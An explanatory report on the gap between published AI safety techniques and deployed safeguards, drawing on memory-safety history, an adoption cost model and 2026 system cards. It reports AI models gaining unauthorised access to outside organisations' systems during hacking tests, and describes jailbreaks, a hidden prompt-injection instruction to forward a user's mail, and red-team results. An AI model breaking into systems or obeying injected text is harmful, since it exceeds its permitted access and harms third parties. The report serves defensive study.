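# Why safety techniques from research fail to reach deployed AI systems

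## From a published safety technique to a deployed one

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether through their own errors or through misuse. Much of this research produces safeguards, also called defences, such as filters that block dangerous requests or training methods that make a model harder to trick. Universities and AI companies publish many safeguards every year, but AI products such as chatbots and coding assistants use far fewer of them.

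When a published safety technique is not deployed, the reasons are mostly practical. A safeguard may need too much computing power or require engineers to rebuild the system it protects. It may block harmless requests, require rare expertise, or burden users with decisions they do not want to make. Some safeguards work only in the tests their inventors chose. Sometimes the company that would pay for a safeguard would see little of the benefit. Software security faced the same obstacles decades earlier, and its history helps show which ones were overcome and why.

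A safeguard counts as deployed when it runs by default on real users' traffic. This excludes demonstrations in papers, trials, and optional settings that most customers never switch on.

### How an AI product is built

A chatbot runs on a model, a very large set of numbers that a developer has adjusted until the model produces useful text. The developer then trains the model further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, mainly by having people rate its answers and adjusting it to produce more like the ones they rate highly.

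Users always interact with the model through ordinary software, which assembles the text the model receives and passes back its reply. That text usually begins with a system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions, followed by the user's request. Many products are now agents, meaning the model can also call tools to search the web, read a mailbox or run code. Whatever a tool returns goes into the same stream of text as the instructions, which causes many problems.

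Developers can add safeguards at nearly every point along this path. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, starts with the training data, from which developers can remove dangerous material such as certain virology papers. During training, they can write attacks and teach the model to withstand them. Once the product is running, software can screen each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. It can also inspect the model's internal numerical states, or the working notes that some models write before answering. For agents, developers can use sandboxing to limit which files and websites the agent can access, or have a person approve an action before the agent takes it.

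Each of these measures has known weaknesses, so developers use several together. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth. If one measure fails, another may still work.

The cost of a safeguard depends partly on where developers add it. Changing the training data requires a new training run but adds nothing to the cost of answering a question. Engineers can add an outside filter to a finished model, but running it adds to the cost of every request.

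### Attacks, filters and their costs

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a user who wants to hot-wire a car. The user asks in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch, and in another which wires to join. Neither question looks like a request for help with theft. Many current models resist most published jailbreaks, according to the report, but attackers keep finding new ones.

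Prompt injection works differently, because the user is the victim. An attacker hides instructions in content that an agent will read. For example, a web page that a user asks an agent to summarise might contain, in white text on a white background, an order to forward the user's mail to a stranger. An agent that treats all text alike may obey. One remedy is to train the model to prioritise the system prompt, then the user, then tool output. Filters designed for chatbots may not help much here. *AgentRedBench* (2026), a study of attacks on agents connected to business software, notes that four well-known guard models were trained on chat-style data, not tool output.

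Most such filters are classifiers, models that label text as harmful or harmless. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe two they built at the AI company Anthropic. They listed permitted subjects, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. They then had a language model generate examples of each and trained the classifiers on the result. One classifier reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway through.

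A false positive is a harmless input or output that a safeguard flags as harmful, such as a student's question about cleaning products that a chemical-weapons filter blocks. With the Anthropic classifiers in place, refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 3,800 extra refusals per million requests. Presumably most of the people refused wanted nothing dangerous.

Overhead is the extra computing cost of a safeguard, as a percentage of the cost of the unprotected system. Sharma and colleagues measured an overhead of 23.7%, so a service that spent $100 on computing without the safeguard would spend about $124 with it.

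A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows, can do and wants. Sharma and colleagues worried about people without scientific training who want to build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Such people cannot check the answers they get and need detailed help with many steps, so a defense has to stop "universal" jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in the field. A trained chemist who lacks a single fact falls outside this threat model, so a good result against universal jailbreaks is weak evidence that the defense would stop the chemist.

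### The stages of deployment

A technique usually passes through four stages: a paper, a working prototype, a trial on real traffic, and a default setting in a product. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) adapts to machine learning a formal scale of this kind that spacecraft engineers have long used.

Many techniques stall after publication because nobody else can run them. In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) examined 744 machine-learning papers from the four leading computer security conferences between 2013 and 2022. They found no code for 60% of the papers. Where code existed, they followed the instructions and allowed up to an hour for repairs, but 56% of it still did not run. Fewer than one paper in five therefore had working code. The sample covers machine learning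 in security generally, not AI safeguards in particular, but I see no obvious reason safeguards would do much better.

Research code that once worked can be hard to reuse. *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (Ballon, 2026) reports on a study of 97 pieces of research software that independent reviewers had already run successfully. About 12% had since vanished or lost essential parts, and another 23 needed unusual hardware or software. Of the remaining 62, the researchers got 43 running within an hour, and only 23 with less than ten minutes of active effort. Three had stopped working within four months of their review.

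When a technique moves from prototype to trial, it has to work with ordinary users and the rest of the product. The earliest prototype of Anthropic's classifiers held up well against more than 3,000 hours of attacks by hired testers, but it refused far more requests than later versions. One tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a mistake in the surrounding software, which kept sending text for a short while after the classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues judged the improved version, with the 23.7% overhead and the 0.38-point rise in refusals, viable for deployment. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked on the earlier system, wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that this same overhead and rise in refusals had limited its viability. They tested a successor that needed less compute in a shadow deployment,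 where it judged a month of live requests without acting on its verdicts, and it flagged 0.05% of them.

Few outside researchers can run a trial on live user traffic, because they have none. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents that search the web and write reports, found that 55.9% of studies used simulated or offline data and 32.4% used the real web.

The last step, from a successful trial to a default setting, depends as much on budgets as on engineering. Lavin and colleagues observe that companies commonly pause projects after a proof of concept. They place the "valley of death" at the handoff from researchers to product teams, where managers struggle to find the money and fit the work into their plans. Maughan, Balenson and colleagues (2013), in *Crossing the “Valley of Death”*, used the same phrase for cybersecurity research, where funding ends, the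 researchers move on to new problems, and the finished work goes unused. A researcher whose career depends on publications has little reason to spend a year on someone else's product. Both accounts rest on the experience of people who have managed such projects rather than on data about how many failed.

Some safety techniques do reach deployed systems, and activation probes are one example. An activation probe is a very small classifier that reads a model's internal numerical states instead of its text, so it takes little compute to run. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) took the idea from earlier research and found that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, which real users send frequently. They redesigned the probes, and their findings informed the version that Google put into its Gemini products. The researchers worked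 at Google DeepMind, just as the classifier teams worked at Anthropic. People inside the company can see what real traffic looks like and talk to the engineers who run the product.

The public record probably makes the gap between research and deployment look somewhat wider than it is. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, points out that companies may keep their protections secret, while outsiders who break a system have a strong incentive to publish. A safeguard that is missing from the literature may therefore still be in use.

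### Four precedents from software security

Four fields of software security offer older cases of the same delay.

A memory-safe program reads and writes only the memory it is entitled to use. Without memory safety, an overlong entry in a login form can overwrite neighbouring data and give an attacker control of the machine. Languages that enforce memory safety have existed for decades, but Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026) note in *Escaping the Quicksand* that programmers still write most systems software in C and C++, which do not enforce it.

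Static analysis automatically checks source code for errors without running it. False alarms are a chronic problem, because programmers who see too many of them stop reading the warnings.

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for writing down exactly what a system must and must not do (a specification) and proving that the system complies (formal verification). Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod trace this research to the 1930s and 1940s, and describe many decades in which researchers struggled to persuade industry to adopt it.

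Researchers in usable security study why people ignore, misunderstand or switch off protections that work well in theory. For example, a browser warning about an unsafe website doesn't protect people who have learned to click past it.

In all four fields, researchers argued for the ideas for decades before they came into wide use. The fields are useful evidence because enough time has passed to see what held each idea back and what changed when companies adopted it. Most safeguards for AI models are only a few years old, too recent to show this. Because all four fields were chosen as cases of slow adoption, they cannot show how common slow adoption is.

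### A simple condition for adoption

A company that could deploy a safeguard has to weigh what it gains against what it pays. The inequality below is simple bookkeeping for keeping the costs apart, not a tested economic model. A firm adopts a safeguard when

b × H > R + I + F + U

Every term except b is an amount of money over the same period, say a year.

- H is the harm that the safeguard averts, counting everyone it would have hurt.
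- b is the share of that harm, between 0 and 1, that the firm itself would bear, for example through lawsuits or lost customers.
- R is the running cost, which is mostly overhead.
- I is the integration cost: the one-time work of fitting the safeguard into the existing system, spread over the years of use.
- F is the cost of false positives, such as customers who leave after one refusal too many.
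- U is the cost of the extra work that the safeguard demands of users and developers.

The rest of the harm, (1 − b) × H, falls on other people. Economists call this an externality, an effect on someone other than the decision-maker. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod describe the software market in these terms, saying that vendors gain from releasing products quickly while most of the risk falls on users and society.

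Suppose a company sells an email agent and could add a filter that stops most prompt injections. All the numbers here are invented. The filter would avert $10 million of harm a year, mostly fraud against customers and the people they write to. The company would bear a fifth of that harm, so b is 0.2 and the filter is worth $2 million a year to it. Running the filter costs $1.5 million, integration $0.8 million, false positives $0.5 million, and extra work for users $0.2 million, for a total of $3 million a year. The company would lose $1 million a year by adopting the filter, so it declines, even though society as a whole would have gained $7 million a year.

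If C is the total cost, society gains whenever H is greater than C, but the firm gains only when H is greater than C/b, so their interests conflict when H is between those two values. With b at 0.2, the firm turns down every safeguard whose benefits are less than five times its cost. The firm would adopt the safeguard in this example if a law made it bear more than 30% of the harm. It would also do so if an engineering advance cut the running cost from $1.5 million to $0.4 million, because the total cost would then be $1.9 million and the firm's benefit $2 million.

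In practice, a firm can read R off its computing bill but can only estimate H, which concerns events that have not happened. H also depends on how well the safeguard withstands adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. A filter that does well in a laboratory but badly against a determined attacker averts much less harm than you would expect from its published scores.

Firms also act for reasons that the inequality leaves out. Sharma and colleagues did their work under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary public commitments. The example also assumes that the company bears all of F and U, but it loses nothing from some of the wasted time and wrongly refused requests. A company in that position can err in the other direction and deploy a safeguard that annoys millions of people for very little protection.

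## Which AI safety techniques are in use in 2026

Developers train nearly all leading AI models to refuse harmful requests and resist known attacks, and many also run filters while the model answers. They make far less use of techniques that would explain a model's behaviour or prove it safe. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) described adversarial training, or training against attacks, as "almost ubiquitously used" on state-of-the-art models. It reported "little use to date in production systems" for formal verification and for interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its answers.

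In July, the *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, described a "gap between the state of the art and the state of practice" (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It said that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents.

Surveys like these lag behind products, and companies' own documents give more detail. Two of the most useful are OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the models Sol, Terra and Luna, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, is a good source on watermarking and unlearning.

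### The main techniques

| Technique | What it does | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches a model to decline harmful requests | Standard on leading models | OpenAI, July 2026 |
| Adversarial training | Teaches a model to withstand attacks | Nearly universal on leading models | Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026 |
| Input and output classifiers | Screen requests and answers | In use on Anthropic's general releases and all GPT-5.6 models | Anthropic, August 2026; OpenAI, July 2026 |
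| Activation probes | Read a model's internal states for signs of harm | In use on some Google and OpenAI models | Kramár and colleagues, January 2026; OpenAI, July 2026 |
| Filtering of training data | Removes harmful material before training | In use, but the extent is unclear | OpenAI, July 2026 |
| Watermarking | Hides a signal in AI-generated content | In use, inconsistently | Bengio, Clare and colleagues, November 2025 |
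| Interpretability | Examines how a model reaches its answers | Little used in production | Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026 |
| Formal verification | Proves that a model meets a specification | Little used; does not scale to large models | Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026 |
| Certified robustness | Guarantees that small input changes cannot alter the output | Mostly research; scales poorly | Zhang, May 2026 |
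| Machine unlearning | Suppresses specific knowledge in a trained model | Reliable methods still a research goal | Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, July 2026 |
| Differential privacy | Limits how much one person's data can affect a model | Active research; use on leading chatbots unclear | Zhang, May 2026 |

The safety techniques in regular use either adjust training that developers would do anyway or are added to a finished model. None of them provides guarantees. Formal verification, certified robustness and differential privacy offer mathematical guarantees, but they are among the techniques least often found in products.

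Refusal training alone fails to stop many jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests in the company's own set of jailbreak attempts seeking help with hacking, while a later model, Astra, refused 91.5%. OpenAI also uses two classifiers. A fast one checks whether a conversation touches on the biological, chemical or hacking topics that worry the company. If it does, a slower model compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. On deliberately difficult test cases, the combined system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones.

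OpenAI also filters its training data to reduce personal information and harmful content such as sexual material involving minors. Its description of this filtering does not mention virology or hacking texts. Filtering matters most for models that anyone can download, because users can remove most other safeguards by retraining them. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues call filtering the hardest safeguard to remove after release. In the February report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues cite evidence that it can be ten times as effective at preventing harmful retraining as defences added later. But filtering enormous training datasets is expensive, and the filters make mistakes.

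A watermark might be a slight bias in a model's choice of words or a faint pattern in an image's pixels. Simple editing can remove it. For abusive images, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues regard the science as fairly mature and see standards and adoption as the main barrier.

Developers use unlearning to suppress dangerous knowledge that a model already has, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues cite studies in which researchers restored the knowledge by retraining the model on fewer than 100 examples.

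Certified robustness guarantees that changing an input by less than a chosen amount will not alter the output. Zhang notes that methods with meaningful guarantees for small models often scale badly to larger ones. The guarantee is also a poor fit for chatbots, because a jailbreak is usually new text rather than a slightly altered version of existing text. Proofs about a model's behaviour are similarly hard to scale, and they assume that testing conditions match those in real use.

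Differential privacy adds random noise during training, so that the finished model would be almost the same with or without any one person's data. In its basic form, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Differential privacy is one of the few topics in Zhang's sample with more work on defence than on attack. Bengio, Clare and colleagues do not list it among their 17 kinds of safeguard, but their 2026 report does not cover privacy, so the omission is little evidence about its use.

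### Interpretability and activation probes

Google uses activation probes in Gemini to look for requests for help with cyberattacks. Because these probes are an offshoot of interpretability research, Kramár and colleagues' January 2026 account of them seems to conflict with the international report's finding a month later.

Most of the conflict comes from how the techniques are classified. Bengio, Clare and colleagues list monitors of a model's internal computations separately from interpretability tools, and their remark about production systems concerns interpretability tools. A probe also explains very little, since it only produces a score for harmfulness. More thorough interpretability techniques, which are meant to show what a model is representing and why, are still used mainly for auditing. For example, Anthropic experimented with several of them when it assessed the alignment of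 its model Claude Opus 4.6.

The evidence of deployment is weaker for Anthropic's probes than for Google's. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research from January, reports that both companies have deployed systems in which a probe screens traffic and a larger classifier checks what the probe flags. But Anthropic's trial in *Constitutional Classifiers++* was a shadow deployment, which blocked nothing.

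OpenAI added activation classifiers, its name for probes, to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra in July. If a classifier detects a suspicious pattern while the model is writing, the system pauses the answer. A separate check then decides whether the content is harmful, and the system blocks the answer or lets it continue. OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model because the internal patterns differ, so it has to repeat some of the work for every new model.

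Elsewhere, probes still seem to be uncommon. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026) attributes this to problems with accuracy and overhead, and to the difficulty of locating the harm within a long output. Overhead stays low only if the probe runs inside the software that serves the model. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) found that existing tools for reading internal states were built for offline research and do not run inside that software. Both papers propose a solution to the problem they describe, which is an incentive to emphasize it, but they agree that probes need to be built into the serving software. Google and OpenAI control that software for their own models, but a smaller company that runs a downloaded model may have to adapt someone else's.

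### Safeguards that cover only part of a company's models

A company may use a safeguard on only some of its models. OpenAI's activation classifiers do not cover Luna, the fastest and cheapest GPT-5.6 model, though the two-step screening does.

The safeguards that apply can also depend on the customer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI gives vetted security researchers and biologists more permissive settings, but still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help.

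In mid-2026 the most serious gaps were in the companies' own testing. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI had run the test without its production classifiers and with the models' refusals weakened, and wrote that its deployment safeguards were "intentionally not enabled".

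Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later raised the number of incidents to four. The models in the first three had run without the usual classifiers and monitoring, but they had kept their safety training. "Without safeguards" therefore meant fewer protections at OpenAI, where the models' refusals were weaker too.

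The companies had a sensible reason for switching the filters off, since a test of what a model can do is not very informative if a classifier stops the model halfway. But a test without filters needs other protection, and Anthropic admitted in August that it had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment.

Anthropic and OpenAI both believe that their public safeguards would have prevented the incidents. OpenAI cited retrospective testing, while Anthropic did not describe a test. These are the companies' judgements of their own products, but if they are right, working safeguards were already running on users' traffic and were missing where the harm began.

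Anthropic has since added a classifier to its internal cyber tests. The classifier blocks attempts to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its agents.

The problem may extend beyond tests of hacking. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" on models inside the labs, though he did not point to a specific case (Gioino 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Some internal monitoring did exist, but Gioino notes that, by OpenAI's own account, its monitoring failed to flag what the models were doing in the Hugging Face incident.

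### Defences that outsiders cannot see

Companies have good reasons to keep some defences secret. The safeguards section of OpenAI's system card summarises a longer internal report, which contains details that could help attackers.

Zhang's example of a gap that secrecy might explain is model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by sending it many questions. Researchers who surveyed the field were "not aware of industry defense solutions" for several types of this attack.

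Some safeguards become public only because the company discloses them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, described measures that make the model less effective at helping to develop frontier language models. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison highlighted the passage in a post titled *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). Anthropic revised its description of the measures a day later.

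Published claims can also make protection look better than it is. A developer may say a classifier is "in use" without saying which customers it covers or how often it fails. Developers differ widely in how much they disclose, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues found no standardised external audits of whether companies follow their own safety frameworks.

A lack of public evidence that developers use a technique is a better sign that they don't use it for some techniques than for others. Developers are unlikely to be secretly using formal verification, because nobody has shown how to make the proofs work for large models. Secret use of differential privacy and unlearning is more plausible, because a developer could apply them during training without outsiders noticing. Unlearning's main weakness, that retraining can undo it, also matters less when outsiders cannot retrain the model.

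## Running cost: memory protections and AI classifiers

A safeguard that runs on every request, or at every step of a program, costs money for as long as it is switched on. Memory safety researchers faced this problem decades ago and kept good records of each protection's overhead and whether anyone adopted it.

### What a memory error is

A program keeps its data in a long row of numbered cells, and a pointer is a variable that holds a cell's number. C and C++ do not check that a pointer leads where the programmer intended. *SoftBound* (Nagarakatte, Zhao and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a bank record with eight bytes for the customer's ID, followed directly by the account balance. If the program copies the text "overflow..." into the ID, the eight letters fill the field and the three dots spill into the balance. On an ordinary PC, the balance would then be 3,026,478.

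This is a spatial error, in which a pointer strays outside the object it belongs to. In a temporal error, the program frees memory and reuses it for something else, but an old pointer still points to it. Attackers look for both because a stray write can change not only a balance but also the address of the code that the program will run next.

### Why strong protections went unused

Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2013), in *SoK: Eternal War in Memory*, asked why such attacks still worked after 30 years of research on stopping them. Researchers had proposed plenty of defences, but most were not in use. Szekeres and colleagues compared them on overhead and on several practical requirements:

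- False positives: a protection must not crash a healthy program.
- Source compatibility: programmers should not have to edit their code.
- Binary compatibility: a protected program must still work with libraries that nobody has rebuilt.
- Modularity: engineers must be able to protect each library separately.

They found that techniques with an overhead above roughly 10% tended not to spread. Some people in industry put the limit at 5%. These are some of the techniques they compared:

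| Protection | Average overhead | Worst case | In use in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable memory | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Address randomisation | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Stack cookies | 0% | 5% | Yes |
| Shadow stack | 5% | 12% | No |
| Address randomisation of whole programs (32-bit) | 10% | 26% | No |
| Write Integrity Testing | 10% | 25% | No |
| SoftBound | 67% | 150% | No |
| SoftBound with temporal checks | 116% | 300% | No |

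The figures come from the inventors of each technique, who used different machines and test programs, so they are only rough guides.

All three protections that shipped are simple. A stack cookie is a random number placed between a function's local data and the address the function will return to. An overflow that reaches that address usually overwrites the cookie first, and the program stops if the cookie has changed. Non-executable memory prevents the processor from running data as code. Address randomisation moves code and data to unpredictable places, so an attacker does not know which addresses to target. By 2013, attackers had found ways around all three, for instance by reusing code already in the program or by making the program leak an address.

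Address randomisation is the clearest evidence that overhead mattered, because the table includes two uses of it with different overheads. Most Linux distributions randomised the location of libraries, which added almost no overhead, but left the main program at a fixed address because moving it slowed 32-bit machines by about 10%.

But low overhead did not guarantee adoption. The shadow stack, which keeps a second copy of return addresses, had an overhead of 5% and went unused. So did Write Integrity Testing, which limits the objects that each pointer may write to. Szekeres and colleagues attribute its failure to compatibility and modularity problems. Every protection in the table that shipped had an average overhead close to zero, so 10% looks like a generous estimate of what industry would accept.

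### SoftBound

SoftBound shows how much overhead thorough protection added. When a program creates a pointer, SoftBound records the first and last addresses that the pointer may use. It keeps these bounds in a separate table, so the layout of the program's data does not change. Before each use of the pointer, extra code checks the bounds and stops the program if the access would fall outside them. In the bank example, the bounds of the ID field end after eight bytes, so the copy fails at the ninth.

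Nagarakatte and colleagues proved mathematically that this technique catches every spatial error, and they ran it on 272,000 lines of C without changing the code. The guarantee holds only if every part of the program has the checks. A library without them can move a pointer and leave the recorded bounds out of date, which causes false alarms.

Across 23 test programs the average overhead was 67%, so a one-minute job would take about 100 seconds. Nagarakatte and colleagues thought this was "likely acceptable" for security-critical software. They also offered a mode that checked only writes, on the theory that nearly every attack needs at least one bad write. This reduced the overhead to 22%.

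Neither expectation has held up well. *Not Quite Write* (Jacobs and Volckaert, 2024) showed that an attacker who controls unchecked reads can often steer the checked writes too, so checking only writes protects much less than its designers believed. The paper also judged that complete checking was still far too slow for ordinary production use, 15 years after SoftBound. *Compiler-Based Memory Safety Instrumentations in Practice* (2025) describes a wide variety of tools for catching spatial errors but reports that "only few of them are actually used".

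### Hardware support

Hardware support can make checks run much faster, but in 2013 Szekeres and colleagues set it aside because they considered adding processor features "unrealistic". Nagarakatte and colleagues had been just as pessimistic. Intel eventually proved both groups wrong by building bounds checking into its processors under the name MPX. *Intel MPX Explained* (2017) concluded that MPX was promising but not yet ready. Programs still ran about 50% slower with it.

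Memory tagging has done better. Arm, which designs the processors in most phones, published a specification for it in 2019. The memory allocator gives each new block a tag chosen at random from 16 and stores the same tag in spare bits of the pointer. The processor compares the two tags on every access. A stray pointer has a 1 in 16 chance of matching, so an attack that needs two stray accesses with independent tags has a 1 in 256 chance of getting through. This is weaker than SoftBound's proven guarantee, but a failed attempt crashes the program, which may reveal the bug to developers.

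How much memory tagging slows programs depends heavily on the chip. In *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)*, Noh, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the slowdown in strict mode, in which the processor checks the tag before it completes the access. On the fastest core of Google's Pixel 8 phone, test programs took 56% longer on average, and one took 6.64 times as long. On AmpereOne, a server chip, the same programs took 10% longer on average. With a newer set of programs, the average slowdown was 3% on AmpereOne and, in preliminary tests, 2% on Apple's M5. Noh and colleagues traced the Pixel's worst results to one design decision about how that core handles writes.

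A looser mode, which reports errors slightly late, brought the Pixel's average down to 8%. Apple refused to use such a mode because it leaves attackers a short window to act.

Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* (2025) describes the first large deployment of tagging by default. Tagging is always on in every iPhone 17 and iPhone Air, and covers the core of the operating system and more than 70 other processes. The work took five years, and the system uses chip area, processor speed and memory. Apple limited the overhead by separating types of data in memory, which stops many attacks without tag checks, and using tags only for the smaller blocks that this method cannot separate. The account is Apple's own, but the M5 measurements by Noh and colleagues make its claim of a small slowdown believable.

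Hardware protection spreads only as fast as people replace their devices. Apple lists Memory Integrity Enforcement for its A19 and M5 processors or later, so older phones and laptops don't have it. On Android, Google offered memory tagging to people who joined a programme for high-risk users, rather than turning it on by default.

Tagging would also miss the bank-account error, because the ID and the balance sit in the same block and share a tag. *SoK: On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations* (Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert, 2026) calls the wider contest "far from resolved" and finds that defences often fail under conditions their designers did not expect.

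### What Anthropic's first classifiers cost

Anthropic's January 2025 classifiers had an estimated overhead of 23.7%, more than twice the level at which memory protections stopped spreading. Sharma and colleagues made the estimate by applying typical prices for reading and writing text to a sample of real conversations. They assumed an efficient implementation, so the actual overhead could have been higher.

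Most of the overhead comes from running the classifiers, which are themselves language models, alongside the model that answers, so it depends on how large they are compared with the model they guard. In the system with 23.7% overhead, both classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku and guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The paper's published cost is for the Haiku version, but its best evidence of robustness comes from a more expensive system, with classifiers built from Sonnet itself. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack that system for rewards of up to $15,000, and about 183 took an active part. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The cheaper Haiku version faced only automated attacks, of which it blocked over 95%, compared with 14% for the model alone.

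Cunningham and colleagues later had people attack a system much like the cheaper one, and it resisted them less well. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got at least half the normal detail on more than five of eight test questions. Testers found 13 of these, four of which worked on all eight questions.

### How the successor cut the cost

Cunningham and colleagues first made the defence stronger and more expensive. The older output classifier read the model's answer without the user's request, and some harmful answers look harmless on their own. Their exchange classifier reads the request and the answer together, while the model is still writing the answer. This more than halved the rate at which testers found high-risk vulnerabilities. The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older pair, because a Haiku-sized model now read the answers instead of a smaller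 one.

They then split the work into a two-stage cascade, much like OpenAI's two-step screening: a small classifier reads every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a larger one for a decision. A false alarm in the small classifier costs some computing but does not refuse anyone, so its designers can set it to be very suspicious. The average cost of checking an exchange is

cost = c1 + p × c2

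where c1 is the cost of the small classifier, c2 is the cost of the large one, and p is the share of exchanges that the small classifier passes on. In this system the small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If c2 is 1, the cost is 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433, or 43% of the cost of running the large classifier on everything. The small classifier accounts for 0.333 of that 0.433, or 77%.

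The cascade cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier. Replacing the large classifier with a newer and better optimised model cut the cost threefold by itself, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 from using two stages. The formula gives 2.3, so the small classifier probably cost somewhat more than a third as much as the large one, or passed on somewhat more than 10% of its inputs.

Under the same formula, the running cost would still be 0.333 even if the small classifier passed nothing on, because it has to read everything. To save much more, Cunningham and colleagues needed a first stage that cost almost nothing to run.

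Cunningham and colleagues used a linear probe, the simplest kind of activation probe. As the guarded model writes, it produces thousands of internal numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The model computes the internal numbers anyway, so the probe's own arithmetic is the only extra work. For one open model from Google, the researchers put this at about 377,000 operations per token, roughly 20,000 times fewer than the 8 billion needed by a small separate classifier.

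An early version of such a probe could react to a single odd word, so Cunningham and colleagues averaged its scores over 16 pieces of text during training and used a similar running average in operation. They also found that the probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes. When the probe passes an exchange on, the final score combines the scores from both, with slightly more weight on the probe's.

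In the trial on live traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the next stage. With c1 close to zero, the formula gives a cost of 0.055, about an eighth of the cascade's 0.433. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold saving.

The headline 40-fold reduction in running cost is relative to the exchange classifier, which cost 50% more to run than the older system. Compared with the older system, the reduction is about 29-fold. If the older system's overhead was still 23.7%, the new system's would be about 0.8%. This is a rough estimate, since the systems guarded different models.

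### How well the cheaper system held up

Cunningham and colleagues tested each design with paid attackers:

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
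| Probe with second-stage classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The probe system takes the least computation to run, yet it also has the best record, which is unusual. In about 1,700 hours of attacks on it, nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions. SoftBound's faster mode saved time by giving up protection, whereas the probe added information that the separate classifiers did not have.

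However, the numbers are too small to rank the last three systems. At the cascade's rate, testers would have found about two high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, so finding only one could easily be luck. At the older system's rate, they would have found about four, so a real improvement over that system is likely but not certain. Anthropic also changed the contest for the cascade and the probe system, replacing four of the eight questions, giving testers sample questions with marking guides, and raising the top reward to $35,000.

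Cunningham and colleagues admit to a more serious limit in a footnote. Expert attackers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools. The paper doesn't report such a result for the probe system or say whether the same experts tried to break it. It also warns that developers who rely on automated tests may build a defence that only does well on those tests.

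### How far the 10% rule holds

Szekeres and colleagues drew the 10% rule from a small set of techniques. Under the condition for adoption given earlier, no particular percentage should matter, because a firm weighs the running cost in money. If a company spends $1 billion a year on computing, an overhead of 23.7% costs it $237 million and an overhead of 0.8% costs it $8 million, and far more safeguards are worth the smaller amount.

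Firms seem to accept more overhead when they fear worse harm. Apple says it aimed its work mainly at spyware makers who spend millions of dollars to attack a small number of people. Anthropic's classifiers, aimed at chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, may be another case. Compute overhead and refusals limited the 2025 system, but Cunningham and colleagues give refusal rates from the first week on production traffic for both the older pair of classifiers and the exchange classifier, which uses more compute. Anthropic apparently ran both on real traffic, so an overhead well above 10% did not rule out deployment.

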